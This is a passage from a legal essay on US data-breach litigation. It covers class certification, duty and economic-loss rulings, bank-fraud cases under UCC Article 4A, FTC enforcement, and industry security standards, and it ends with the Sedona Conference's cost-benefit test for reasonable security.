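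The customers in *In re Brinker Data Incident Litigation* had promising evidence of carelessness. According to Corrigan (2021), the hackers got in through a weak access point that Brinker had already identified in an informal risk assessment. They used malware to steal payment-card data in March and April 2018, and in May Brinker learned that cards used at Chili's were on sale on Joker's Stash, a dark-web marketplace. Customers sued the same month.

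Corrigan certified a nationwide negligence class in April 2021. According to Consumer Privacy World's *Court Certifies Rule 23(b)(3) Damages Class in Data Breach Litigation* (2021), this was the first damages class of individual consumers certified over a payment-card data breach. Corrigan called a class action "perhaps the only" way to decide the customers' claims. Whether Brinker knew its systems were vulnerable, and whether it protected them adequately, had the same answer for every customer.

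To deal with the differences between customers, Corrigan limited the class to people whose data criminals had accessed and who had spent money or time on the consequences. He also accepted a damages model that would pay each member the same standard amounts for lost card rewards, time and expenses, even if that member had no such losses. One plaintiff, Michael Franklin, had used the same card at Whole Foods during a data breach there in 2017. Corrigan thought a jury might handle such cases by reducing damages by an average amount for every member whose data other companies had also lost.

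Brinker appealed. In *Green-Cooper v. Brinker International, Inc*, Tjoflat (2023) held for the Eleventh Circuit that a customer whose card data hackers put up for sale on the dark web has suffered an injury. But two of the three named plaintiffs had eaten at Chili's restaurants when the hackers did not have access there. Franklin had visited one restaurant 13 days before the hackers' access there began and another the day after it ended. Eric Steinmetz had visited his restaurant two days before the access began. That left only Shenika Theus, a Texan with five unauthorized charges. The court also thought that the phrase "accessed by cybercriminals" could cover uninjured people, and it told Corrigan to reconsider whether common questions predominated.

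The Eleventh Circuit left the averages in place. Judge Branch dissented on this point because the model did not tie the payments to losses any plaintiff had actually suffered. Brinker asked the Supreme Court to review the issue, as Public Citizen's *Brinker International, Inc. v. Steinmetz* recounts, but the ruling on averages still stood when the trial court took up the case again.

The class failed anyway in June 2025, when the Middle District of Florida decided *Theus v. Brinker International, Inc* (2025). The court narrowed the definition to people who had fraudulent charges or whose data was on the dark web, and who had spent money or time as a result. It then found that Theus had no way to prove any of this for the whole group. Her evidence that the cards had reached Joker's Stash was an internet article that did not mention Chili's and emails in which an employee of the card processor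 roughly estimated the number of cards at risk. Her own lawyer did not know whether her card had been on the site. Up to 4.5 million people would each have had to show when and where they ate, what happened to their card and what they did about it.

The customers did share the questions of whether Brinker had been negligent and how the data breach had happened, but seven years after the first complaint, no jury had considered either. The court said it would dismiss the case unless Theus decided by July 25 to continue alone.

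Other classes have had similar trouble. In *McGlenn*, the judge rejected an expert's method for calculating losses across the class, according to *4 Important Class Cert. Issues From 2 Data Breach Cases*, an article from the law firm Wiley. Maatman and Riley count about 4,630 new data-privacy class actions from 2023 to 2025 but only 15 certification rulings in data-breach cases. Plaintiffs won four of those rulings. Even a successful class action may compensate very few people. Corrigan cited the settlement with Heartland, a payment processor, which covered more than 130 million people. Only 290 of them filed claims, and 11 were valid.

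### Remedies for uncertain causation

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for plaintiffs who could not prove which defendant had hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved DES, a drug that many manufacturers had sold for use in pregnancy and that caused cancer in some of the women's daughters years later. The daughters seldom knew who had made their mothers' pills. The same court let them sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug, with each company paying damages in proportion to its market share. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each of the five companies in the Social Security example would owe $1,000.

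Another remedy is to award damages in proportion to risk, which courts have done mainly in medical cases. In 1983 the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so a "more likely than not" rule would have barred the claim. Many states now award part of the full damages for a lost chance. If a court treated the 4,000 identity-theft victims similarly, each would receive $250 of a $1,000 loss. The company would pay $1 million, which equals the harm it caused, but each victim would receive the wrong amount, as would also happen if courts compensated people for future risk.

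Neither remedy has become established in data-breach cases, partly because the facts are too different. DES pills were chemically alike, and sales figures gave a rough measure of each maker's responsibility. Data breaches differ in what the hackers took and what they did with it, and no one can list every place from which a Social Security number might have leaked. Both hunters in *Summers* had been careless, whereas some companies lose data despite reasonable care, so a court would have to judge each company's security before dividing the loss. A plaintiff in federal court must also trace the injury to the defendant to have standing.

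Another obstacle is that courts are reluctant to count risk as a harm. *Damages Theories in Data Breach Litigation* (Boos, Givens and Larry, 2015) describes a 2007 case in which the Seventh Circuit accepted that an increased risk of identity theft gave bank customers standing, but upheld the dismissal of their suit because the risk did not amount to damages.

Two of Brandt's fellow plaintiffs in the Tri-West case made a narrower claim, for the cost of credit monitoring. They compared it to the medical tests that some states make polluters pay for when they expose people to toxic substances. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the same principle could apply but still rejected the claims. It reasoned that the burglars had taken other hardware too and might not have wanted the data, and that the customers could have put fraud alerts on their credit files for free.

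Corrigan's average reduction for people caught in several data breaches came close to making damages proportional to risk, but the class failed before a jury could consider this approach. In *Liability for Data Injuries*, Kesan and Hayes propose that courts recognize a duty to secure data, and they also propose a compensation fund for data injuries. A fund could pay victims without establishing whose data breach had harmed them, but it would not have to decide whether any of the companies had been careless.

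## What have judges and juries said reasonable security requires?

A plaintiff who can prove a loss and trace it to one company must still show that the company owed a duty to protect the data and failed to take reasonable care of it. Judges have written much more about the duty than about what reasonable care requires.

### Whether there is a duty at all

People usually have no legal duty to protect others from a stranger's crime, and a hacked company can argue that this rule covers it. Plaintiffs answer that the company created the danger by collecting the data and keeping it where hackers could reach it. State courts have the final say on negligence law, and they have disagreed on this question.

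The leading case for plaintiffs involved the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a hospital system. Thieves took the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees and used some of the information to file false tax returns. UPMC had required employees to provide this information as a condition of their jobs. The employees sued in 2014, alleging that UPMC had stored the data without proper encryption, adequate firewalls or an adequate way of checking who was logging in.

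The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim, fearing that a duty to protect data would bring "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" and might put organizations out of business. The judge noted that Pennsylvania's legislature had only required companies to tell people about a data breach. The judge also believed that there was no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data, and that expert witnesses and juries could not develop one through litigation. A divided appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because it thought employers should not have to spend heavily on security when nothing could rule out data breaches altogether. Judge Musmanno dissented, replying that a duty can be worth imposing even if it does not prevent every harm.

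In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected both rulings. The justices held that they were applying an existing duty to new facts. Anyone whose own actions create a risk must take reasonable care to protect others from it, and UPMC had acted by collecting the data and storing it on internet-connected computers. The thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC, because weak security would let a criminal steal the data. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) describes this as the first state supreme court decision formally recognizing such a duty. Because the justices considered the duty an existing one, they could skip the policy analysis in which the trial judge had expressed doubts about juries. They did not say what UPMC should have done to protect the data, and the parties settled in 2021.

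Six months after *Dittman*, the Supreme Court of Georgia reached the opposite conclusion in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019). An employee of the state's labor department had accidentally emailed about 1,000 people a spreadsheet with the names, Social Security numbers and contact details of more than 4,000 people who had applied for benefits, SecurityWeek reported. One of the applicants, Thomas McConnell, relied on a 1982 Georgia decision that referred to a general duty "to all the world" not to expose people to unreasonable risk, a principle very close to the one that decided *Dittman*. The 1982 case concerned a patient who killed his wife while on a weekend pass from a psychiatric hospital. The court disapproved the passage about a general duty and held that the department had owed McConnell no duty to protect his information from careless disclosure, according to Midpage's case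 summary, *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019).

The facts were also weaker than those in the UPMC case. FBT Gibbons' *Georgia Disallows State-Law Claims for Negligent Disclosure of Personal Data* notes that the plaintiffs alleged neither a criminal act nor any identity theft. In *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit held that Georgia law could still require an employer to guard against a foreseeable attack. A ransomware attack on Paradies, an airport retailer, had exposed the Social Security numbers of about 76,000 current and former employees. Georgia and Pennsylvania may therefore have similar rules for employers whose data hackers steal, although the Georgia Supreme Court has not ruled on such a case.

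Illinois courts have changed their position on whether there is a duty to safeguard personal information. In *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), a mailing had disclosed the Social Security numbers of more than 1,700 former school employees. The Illinois Appellate Court refused to create such a duty because the legislature had recently addressed the subject and required only notice to the people affected. An amendment that took effect in 2017 required anyone holding Illinois residents' data to maintain "reasonable security measures". In *Flores v. Aon Corp* (2023), the same court held that *Cooney*'s reasoning no longer applied.

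Aon, a professional services company that manages employee benefits, discovered in February 2022 that an intruder had been accessing its systems since December 2020. The judges weighed how foreseeable and likely the harm was, how burdensome it would be to protect against, and the consequences of placing that burden on Aon. They noted that Aon sells cybersecurity services, so it knew the risks and could protect its own data without great difficulty. This resembles the Hand formula, but the judges used no figures and named no precaution that Aon had missed.

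Federal judges applying Illinois law have followed *Flores*. In January 2024, one let a negligence claim against a Chicago-area nonprofit proceed, as Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses Five Of Six Causes of Action* (2024) reports. In June 2025, the Illinois Appellate Court revived part of a suit by employees of a candy company, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Olson v. Ferrara Candy Company* (2025). The state's supreme court has not settled the question, because it decided *Petta*, its 2025 data-breach case, on standing.

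Kesan and Hayes argue that courts should recognize the duty everywhere. They believe psychological biases lead companies and individuals to underestimate the danger of a cyberattack, so companies will protect data too little unless the law requires more. The Pennsylvania judges who rejected the duty had assumed that employers already had enough reason to protect data. Neither position affects what a company must do once a court finds a duty. The Illinois statute requires "reasonable security measures", and *Flores* added a similar duty under judge-made law, but neither specifies which measures are reasonable.

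### Losses of money alone

A plaintiff who establishes a duty can still lose under the economic loss rule, which in its strict form bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. In an older Pennsylvania case, a train derailment forced a factory to cut production, and its workers sued the railroad for lost wages. The court refused to allow the suit because anyone further along the economic chain could then have sued as well. Identity theft usually causes financial loss but no physical injury, so the strict rule would end most data-breach suits. UPMC told the Pennsylvania court that most courts facing the question had dismissed negligence claims on this ground.

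The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the rule depends on where the duty comes from. If a contract created the duty, the injured party must sue for breach of contract. If the duty exists independently of any contract, the injured party may sue for negligence even when the only loss is money, as clients already do when an accountant or lawyer is careless. UPMC's duty came from its decision to collect and store the data, so the employees could sue. An Illinois court reached the same result in *Flores*, where Aon had no express contract with the plaintiffs about protecting their information.

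Businesses that do have contracts about data security have found it harder to sue for negligence. In December 2012, hackers installed malware in the systems of Schnucks, a Midwestern grocery chain, and collected card data at 79 of its 100 stores. Schnucks learned of the breach on March 14, 2013, and announced it on March 30. The hackers may have captured data from 2.4 million cards, including more than 300,000 in the 16 days before the announcement. The banks that had issued the cards had to refund their customers and replace the cards, and four of them sued Schnucks. Many consumers lose data-breach suits because they can't show harm, but these banks could, since they had already paid these costs.

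The four banks lost anyway in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018). The Seventh Circuit explained that every participant in a card network agrees by contract to security rules and to a system of fines and reimbursement. Schnucks had no direct contract with the banks, but all of them had joined the same set of agreements and accepted its risks. The judges compared it to a large construction project, where a subcontractor's delay may cost another firm money although the two have no contract with each other. They thought merchants already paid for poor security through the card networks, and they saw no need to allow a negligence suit as well.

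This argument depends on the networks charging careless merchants enough. The banks estimated their losses at tens of millions of dollars, while the networks charged Schnucks a little over $1.5 million. If the estimate was right, the charge covered less than a tenth of the damage. But the banks did not explain why the reimbursement system was inadequate, and the court held that the details of the contractual remedy did not matter as long as one existed.

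The Seventh Circuit was predicting how Illinois and Missouri courts would rule, as federal judges must do when state judges have not decided a question. Based on *Cooney*, it also predicted that Illinois would find no duty to safeguard data, which *Flores* contradicted five years later. The ruling on economic loss is more likely to last, because *Flores* relied on the absence of a contract.

Other federal courts have disagreed about banks' claims. CU Times (2018), a credit union trade publication, reports that the First and Third Circuits reached results like the Seventh Circuit's. The Fifth Circuit, applying New Jersey law, let banks sue the payment processor Heartland, at least while it was unclear what their contracts allowed them to recover. None of these disputes required a judge to decide whether the company's security was good enough.

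### What counted as adequate security

Some judges have considered a company's actual security. In *Guin v. Brazos Higher Education Service* (2006), a burglar stole a student-loan company's laptop from an employee's home. A borrower sued for negligence, arguing that the company should have encrypted its customers' data. A federal judge in Minnesota granted the company summary judgment because it had written security policies and had assessed its risks, and the federal law on financial privacy did not require encryption. The judge also thought the burglary was hard to foresee, partly because the employee lived in a fairly safe neighborhood. By this reasoning, a company that had written policies and assessed its risks could leave data unencrypted with little risk of liability.

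In 2009 a federal judge in Illinois refused to grant summary judgment to a bank called Citizens Financial because a jury could find that it had been careless in delaying a security improvement. A thief had used a couple's username and password to take $26,500 from their home-equity credit line. Federal banking regulators had advised in 2005 that a password alone was too weak for risky online transactions, but the bank had been slow to add a further check.

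Judges have described adequate security most fully in disputes over stolen money, under a commercial statute and not under negligence law. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers electronic payments between businesses and their banks. If a thief sends a payment that the customer did not authorize, the bank normally bears the loss. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. In deciding what is commercially reasonable, the judge considers:

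- the wishes the customer has expressed to the bank
- the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments
- the other procedures the bank offered
- the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use.

Article 4A avoids most of the obstacles that end data-breach suits. The customer can show how much money left its account and which bank sent it, so harm and causation are rarely in doubt. The judge also decides whether the bank's security was commercially reasonable, and has to give written reasons.

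In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit used this test against a bank. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves sent $588,851 from the account of Patco, a building firm in Maine, to strangers. They had the firm's login details and the correct answers to its security questions. The bank recovered part of the money, leaving Patco with a loss of about $345,000.

Patco normally used the account to pay its staff once a week from one office. The stolen payments were larger and were sent from elsewhere on unusual days. Because of these differences, the bank's software gave the payments high risk scores, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or called Patco. When a score was high, the software only asked the security questions, which the thieves could answer.

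The bank had also weakened those questions a year earlier. It had at first asked them for payments that exceeded $100,000 or looked suspicious, and then lowered the threshold to $1 for every customer. Patco's employees then typed the answers every time they paid anyone, so malware that records keystrokes was much more likely to capture them. The judges faulted the bank for applying one setting to all customers when the statute directs attention to each customer's circumstances.

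The First Circuit held that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable. It stressed that the bank's failures had to be considered together. The bank had increased the risk that thieves would steal the answers and then ignored warnings from its own software. The decision did not require all banks to call customers or stop using security questions. It left open whether Patco had failed to meet an obligation of its own and suggested that the two sides consider settling, which they did within months.

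Two years later, the Eighth Circuit ruled for a bank in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Choice, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers and sellers, lost $440,000 in March 2010 when thieves sent it to a bank account in Cyprus. The thieves had infected an employee's computer, stolen the password and made their own connection look as if it came from that computer. BancorpSouth had checked both the password and the computer and found nothing wrong.

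The bank had also offered dual control, under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it with a separate login. Choice declined in writing, because often only one suitable employee was in the office. A few months before the theft, Choice asked whether the bank could block payments to foreign banks. The bank said it could not and recommended dual control again. Under Article 4A, a customer that refuses a commercially reasonable procedure and accepts the risk in writing bears the loss if the bank follows the weaker procedure the customer chose.

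Choice argued, much as Patco had, that its bank, BancorpSouth, should also have had someone look for suspicious payments. The Eighth Circuit disagreed because customers want payments to go out quickly, the bank handled a large number of them, and the dual control it had offered Choice would have made the theft much harder. Patco's bank, by contrast, had received a warning about the particular payments and had not acted on it.

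A bank can also be held liable for fraudulent payments even when its security procedure was commercially reasonable. In 2009 an employee of Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, answered a fraudulent email, and thieves then sent more than 90 payments from the company's account at Comerica in one day. A federal judge found Comerica's procedure commercially reasonable. After a trial without a jury in 2011, the same judge still held Comerica liable for about $560,000, because the bank had not shown that it acted in good faith when it let the payments continue.

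A bank could learn from these cases to act on its own alerts and to offer stronger protection to customers who might refuse it. The cases are less useful to a hospital that stores Social Security numbers, because a patient seldom chooses among security procedures and has no usual pattern of payments for a court to examine. The statute also specifies who pays if the bank cannot show that its security was adequate, whereas in a negligence suit the plaintiff must prove that the defendant's security was inadequate.

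### A trial in Kansas City

The insurer Hiscox, a client of the law firm Warden Grier, sued the firm for negligence over a data breach, and a federal jury in Kansas City considered the claim in March 2022. After the breach, the firm identified the Hiscox files that the hackers might have reached and gave Hiscox access to them. It declined to work out whose personal information was in the files, so Hiscox did this itself and sought more than $1.3 million for the cost.

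Warden Grier's lawyer argued that the firm was a service provider and that Hiscox, as the data's owner, was responsible for identifying and notifying the people affected. On that view, Hiscox had paid only for work that was its own responsibility. The jury cleared the firm in about two hours. Hogan Lovells' *Data breach response liability* (2022) calls the trial the first of its kind and suggests that other juries might divide responsibility between service providers and data owners in the same way.

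It is unclear why the jury cleared the firm. Jurors may have thought that the firm had done enough, that the task was never its responsibility, or that Hiscox would have spent the money anyway. The dispute also concerned only what happened after the hackers got in. Hogan Lovells notes that the case offers no guidance on how a company should protect data beforehand.

Trials on behalf of large groups of victims have been harder to find. In TechTarget's undated article *How and why data breach lawsuits are settled*, John Yanchunis, a plaintiffs' lawyer whose firm sued Equifax and Yahoo, said he knew of no data-breach class action that had gone to trial. Edgeworth Economics' *Value of Personal Information and Data Breach Class Action Settlements*, also undated, reports that none had reached a verdict. Maatman and Riley's summary of 2025 describes dismissals, settlements and certification rulings,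 but no trial.

### How the suits end

Maatman and Riley also count the cases each year, and their figures show that the growth in lawsuits has added little to the number of rulings.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Class actions filed | 1,488 | 1,822 |
| Rulings on motions to dismiss | 265 | 222 |
| Complaint dismissed in full | 103 | 81 |
| Complaint dismissed in part | 68 | 69 |
| Motion denied | 94 | 72 |
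| Class-certification rulings | 5 | 3 |

Courts issued about one ruling on a motion to dismiss for every eight new suits in 2025, compared with one for every six in 2024. Many of the rulings concerned suits from earlier years, so these ratios are not the share of cases that reach a ruling. The filing totals may also slightly overcount data-breach suits, because Maatman and Riley use "data privacy" and "data breach" interchangeably. Plaintiffs filed only 109 such suits in 2018.

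Maatman and Riley's firm, Duane Morris, defends companies, and this affects how they present the numbers. They give defendants a success rate of 67.5% in 2025, which counts a partial dismissal as a win. At least one claim survived in 141 of the 222 rulings, or 64%. A partial dismissal can leave the negligence claim in place, as in the January 2024 ruling on the Chicago-area nonprofit, where the judge dismissed the other five claims. Such a ruling counts as a success for the defendant even though the question of reasonable care is still open.

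Data-breach cases usually settle before a judge or jury decides what reasonable security requires. Maatman and Riley, who represent defendants, think that plaintiffs' lawyers have seen how rarely judges certify a class and prefer to settle early, before they have invested much. Yanchunis, who represents plaintiffs, says companies settle because they fear a large award and don't want to look indifferent to their customers' privacy. Each explanation is a little favorable to the lawyers' own clients, but both could be true, since a cheap early settlement can suit both sides.

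An older study suggests which breaches lead to lawsuits and which lawsuits settle. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined the court records of more than 230 federal suits. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and more than six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when a judge had certified a class.

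These are only correlations, but they are consistent with companies' incentives. Companies most want to settle cases with real losses and a certified class, which are also the cases most likely to reach a jury on the question of care. Judges therefore write disproportionately about weaker suits, which may help explain why there is so much case law on harm.

In *Unto the (Data) Breach*, Tschider (2025) studied 225 cases from 2005 to 2022, from filing to outcome. She argues that obstacles to legal principles coming together have "stunted" the growth of this body of law. The Pennsylvania trial judge predicted in 2015 that juries and experts would not develop a standard for data security. That prediction remains untested because so few cases have reached a verdict.

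### Learning from complaints

Companies can learn from these suits before a verdict. When a judge refuses to dismiss a negligence claim, other companies can read the complaint to see which omissions the court was willing to treat as possible carelessness. *Data Breach Class Action Review* (2025) observes that negligence claims often survive motions to dismiss because changing industry guidelines may serve as the standard of care. A company's lawyers can compare its security with the guidelines plaintiffs cite.

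The lists in these complaints are fairly consistent. UPMC's employees alleged failures in encryption, firewalls, authentication and network monitoring. The banks that sued Schnucks named antivirus software, firewalls, separation between parts of the network, encryption of payment data, monitoring of access, and a second check beyond a password for remote logins. A security manager who needs money for one of these measures can show the board that plaintiffs cite its absence in lawsuits.

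A complaint is still a poor guide to how much security is enough. Lawyers write it after the intrusion, when the weak point is easier to see, and they have an incentive to list every measure that might have helped. In *Ramirez*, the Eleventh Circuit did not expect a former employee to know the details of the company's security before discovery, so a fairly general account was sufficient. That is fair to the employee, but other companies can learn little from a general account about which measures to adopt.

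Complaints also leave out cost. A company may learn from them that plaintiffs will criticize it for failing to encrypt a database, but not whether a court would excuse the failure if encryption were very expensive or the data nearly worthless to thieves. It also can't learn what would happen if it encrypted the database but neglected something else. The First Circuit could address that kind of question in *Patco* because it had evidence of how the bank's software worked, what the bank knew and which alternatives it had.

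## If not from verdicts, where did the security standard come from, and how long did it take?

Regulators, card companies and technical bodies wrote most of what now counts as reasonable security, and they did so while the lawsuits were going on. *The Duty of Data Security* (McGeveran 2019) surveys the rules that tell American companies how to protect personal data, but it leaves out court rulings because judges so seldom address what the duty requires. Of 163 data-breach decisions from 1993 to 2017 that Tschider collected for McGeveran, fewer than two dozen had any real discussion of it, and eight of those concerned one narrow federal statute.

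### Settlements with the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of its founding statute. In its first security cases, in 2002, it alleged that Eli Lilly and Microsoft had deceived customers by promising strong security and not providing it. In 2005 it began a long series of cases against companies whose weak security had let hackers reach customers' data. The vast majority of these cases settled, as Judge Ambro noted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015).

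A practice is unfair under the statute if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because a likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone has lost money, when many private plaintiffs would lack standing.

A company that settles admits no fault but agrees to set up a security program. The FTC publishes its complaint and the settlement, and privacy lawyers study both to learn which omissions the agency objects to. By 2016 it had brought more than 60 such cases. Solove and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog have compared the settlements to common law. McGeveran accepts part of the comparison but points out that nobody argues the other side of a settlement, no independent judge decides it, and the FTC can depart from it later. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first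 offense under Section 5.

The hotel company Wyndham refused to settle with the FTC. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and reached the data of about 619,000 customers. The fraudulent charges came to more than $10 million, according to FindLaw's summary of the ruling. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network, left some customer files unencrypted, and let some users keep default passwords. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told companies which security measures they needed, so punishing Wyndham would violate its constitutional right to fair notice.

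The Third Circuit rejected this argument in August 2015. Because Wyndham had insisted that courts, not the FTC, should interpret the statute, the judges held that it was entitled only to notice of what the statute itself meant. The statute calls for weighing costs and benefits, including the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security and the cost of improving it. The judges accepted that some cases would be close, but held that a company has no right to a rule precise enough to eliminate them all. Wyndham only had to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and the judges said this should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of the practices in the complaint.

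The judges did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and Wyndham settled a few months later. The FTC's allegations also made the ruling easier, because Wyndham's vagueness argument would have been stronger if the dispute had been over how good its firewalls were.

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had more success. In 2005 someone violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer. The program made her documents folder available to millions of strangers. From July 2007 to May 2008 the folder held a file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and arranged for the FTC to get a copy after LabMD declined.

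The FTC filed a complaint against the laboratory LabMD in 2013. The agency's administrative judge dismissed the case for lack of a likely injury, but the commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered LabMD, by then out of business, to install a "reasonably designed" security program. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Judge Tjoflat, writing for the court, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice. But the order did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular, and required it to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A company that disobeys such an order faces penalties, but the FTC needs clear and convincing evidence that it disobeyed. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business advocacy group, explained, the FTC could never produce that evidence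 under such a vague standard. Tjoflat suggested that the court could have enforced a narrow order, such as one requiring LabMD to keep employees from installing unauthorized programs.

*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are compatible because the judges in *Wyndham* asked whether a company could have foreseen that its past conduct might be unlawful, while the order in *LabMD* governed the laboratory's conduct for the next 20 years. "Reasonable" can be clear enough to judge past conduct, because the court has a particular omission to examine, and still be too vague to guide future conduct. A damages suit also concerns past conduct, so *LabMD* does not prevent a jury from finding a company careless.

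Commentators expected the FTC to respond with more detailed orders, and Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement* suggested that these would also show what the agency considers reasonable. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that new orders named specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. The ruling against the FTC had therefore made its standard more useful to other companies.

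### Rules from industry and the states

Card companies could be more precise because they were regulating one kind of transaction. They had put security rules into the contracts that link merchants, banks and payment processors, and in 2004 they combined these rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Schnucks and the banks that sued it had accepted the card networks' rules through such contracts. The standard has three levels of detail. For instance, a merchant must maintain a firewall, more specifically must block direct access from the internet to the systems that handle card data, and more specifically still must filter out traffic with forged addresses. Companies must certify their compliance every year, and the largest need an outside assessor.

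Minnesota wrote part of the card rules into law in 2007. *Minnesota's PCI Law* (Graves, 2008) described this as a small step toward a statutory duty of care. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, also in 2007, saying the market had already assigned responsibility.

The CIS Controls, now maintained by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, date from 2008 and apply to any company. The 2018 version lists 20 recommended practices in order of priority. The first six cover basics such as keeping an inventory of devices and software, checking continually for new weaknesses, and limiting who has administrator access. Each comes with detailed steps. For example, the control on administrator access recommends that employees use separate logins for ordinary work and for changing the system.

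The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, a year after President Obama ordered it. NIST developed it in workshops with companies and academics. The framework is voluntary for private companies and organizes security into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It does not prescribe particular technologies and refers readers to other standards, including the CIS Controls, for the details. A company compares its current security with a target it has set for itself, and NIST encourages it to do more only where the reduction in risk is worth the cost.

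State legislatures began by requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. California passed the first such law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws generally exempt encrypted data, which gave companies a reason to encrypt even though no statute required it. Massachusetts went further with regulations that took effect in 2010, which require anyone holding residents' personal information to have a written security program with ten specified elements.

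New York's financial regulator issued security rules in 2017. After banks and insurers attacked the first draft as inflexible, the regulator rewrote it around each company's own assessment of its risks. It kept some requirements, including yearly tests in which experts try to break into a company's systems. In Congress, data-breach bills had stalled in 2015 and 2016 despite apparent support from both parties, according to sources collected by the legal scholar Solow-Niederman.

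California's security statute requires only "reasonable" procedures. In a 2016 report on 657 data breaches, the state's attorney general explained what that meant, treating the CIS Controls as the minimum and concluding that they could have prevented or limited many of the breaches.

### Do the rules agree?

McGeveran compared fourteen sets of rules, seven from legislatures and regulators and seven from private bodies. Besides those already described, they include the federal security rules for health care and finance, the exam for a leading professional certificate, and the questionnaires that insurers use. He found that all fourteen are based on taking reasonable precautions in proportion to risk. Most require a company to assess its risks, write a policy that fits them and train its staff. They agree on broad principles for network design, such as controlling access, and on a set of gross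 errors to avoid. He dismisses as "balderdash" the claim that nobody can know what the law requires.

The fourteen sets of rules do agree, but they are not all independent. NIST refers to the CIS Controls, California's attorney general adopted them, and New York's rules shaped a model law for insurers. McGeveran sees this borrowing as the normal way law absorbs good practice. It could also spread a mistake in one popular list to the others.

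Gus Hurwitz, a law professor, draws the opposite conclusion from the same material. His *Response to McGeveran's The Duty of Data Security* argues that a standard under which each company measures its own risks and chooses its own precautions is subjective, and therefore "offers no clarity at all". Tschider's *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty* similarly argues that companies regularly analyze their security risks but may still not know which practices a court will call reasonable.

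The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, assigned the problem to a group that included lawyers and judges. Its *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) compares laws from several countries and finds that they list many of the same items, such as encryption and staff training. But the laws do not show how a company should weigh the sensitivity of its data against its limited budget.

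Both sides are partly right, because the rules are similar in what they tell a company to consider but give much less guidance on how much it should do. Equifax, the credit bureau, would have failed under almost any of the fourteen, since it left a known flaw unpatched for about two months before hackers exposed 143 million people's data in 2017. But if a company encrypts its databases, trains its staff and takes three weeks to fix a flaw that looks minor, the company and a plaintiff could both cite the same rules in their favor.

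### The Sedona test

To answer the question of how much, The Sedona Conference adapted the Hand formula. Security is unreasonable if some additional or different control would have cost the company and others less than it would have saved the plaintiff and others:

B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

B is the burden, P the probability of harm and H its size. The number 1 refers to the company's actual security and 2 to the security it would have had with the extra control. The left side is the added burden, and the right side is the reduction in expected harm. The burden includes lost convenience and any new risks the control creates. A court counts only risks that the company knew or could reasonably have known about at the time.

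In the earlier example, a control costing $300,000 a year cut the yearly chance of a $20 million data breach from 3% to 1%. Suppose the company can buy a second control for $250,000 a year that would cut the chance further, to 0.5%.

| Control | Yearly cost | Chance of a data breach | Harm the court counts | Expected harm prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300,000 | 3% to 1% | $20 million | $400,000 | Yes |
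| Second | $250,000 | 1% to 0.5% | $20 million | $100,000 | No |
| First | $300,000 | 3% to 1% | $5 million | $100,000 | No |

The second control fails even though it halves the remaining risk. With the first control in place, the company's expected harm is only $200,000 a year, so no further control costing more than that could pass, however well it worked. A company that stops there and suffers a data breach the next year has still taken reasonable care.

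In the last row, a court has decided that only $5 million of the losses are compensable. The first control now prevents $100,000 of expected harm at a cost of $300,000, so the company may go without it. The result changes when compensable losses fall below $15 million. The Sedona Conference intends this, since its test counts only harm that is legally actionable where it occurs, and it takes no position on whether anxiety or loss of privacy should qualify. Rulings on harm therefore affect how much security the law requires, as well as who can sue. In a state that ignores most of the damage, a company can lawfully spend less on preventing it, although its customers still bear the other $15 million in losses.

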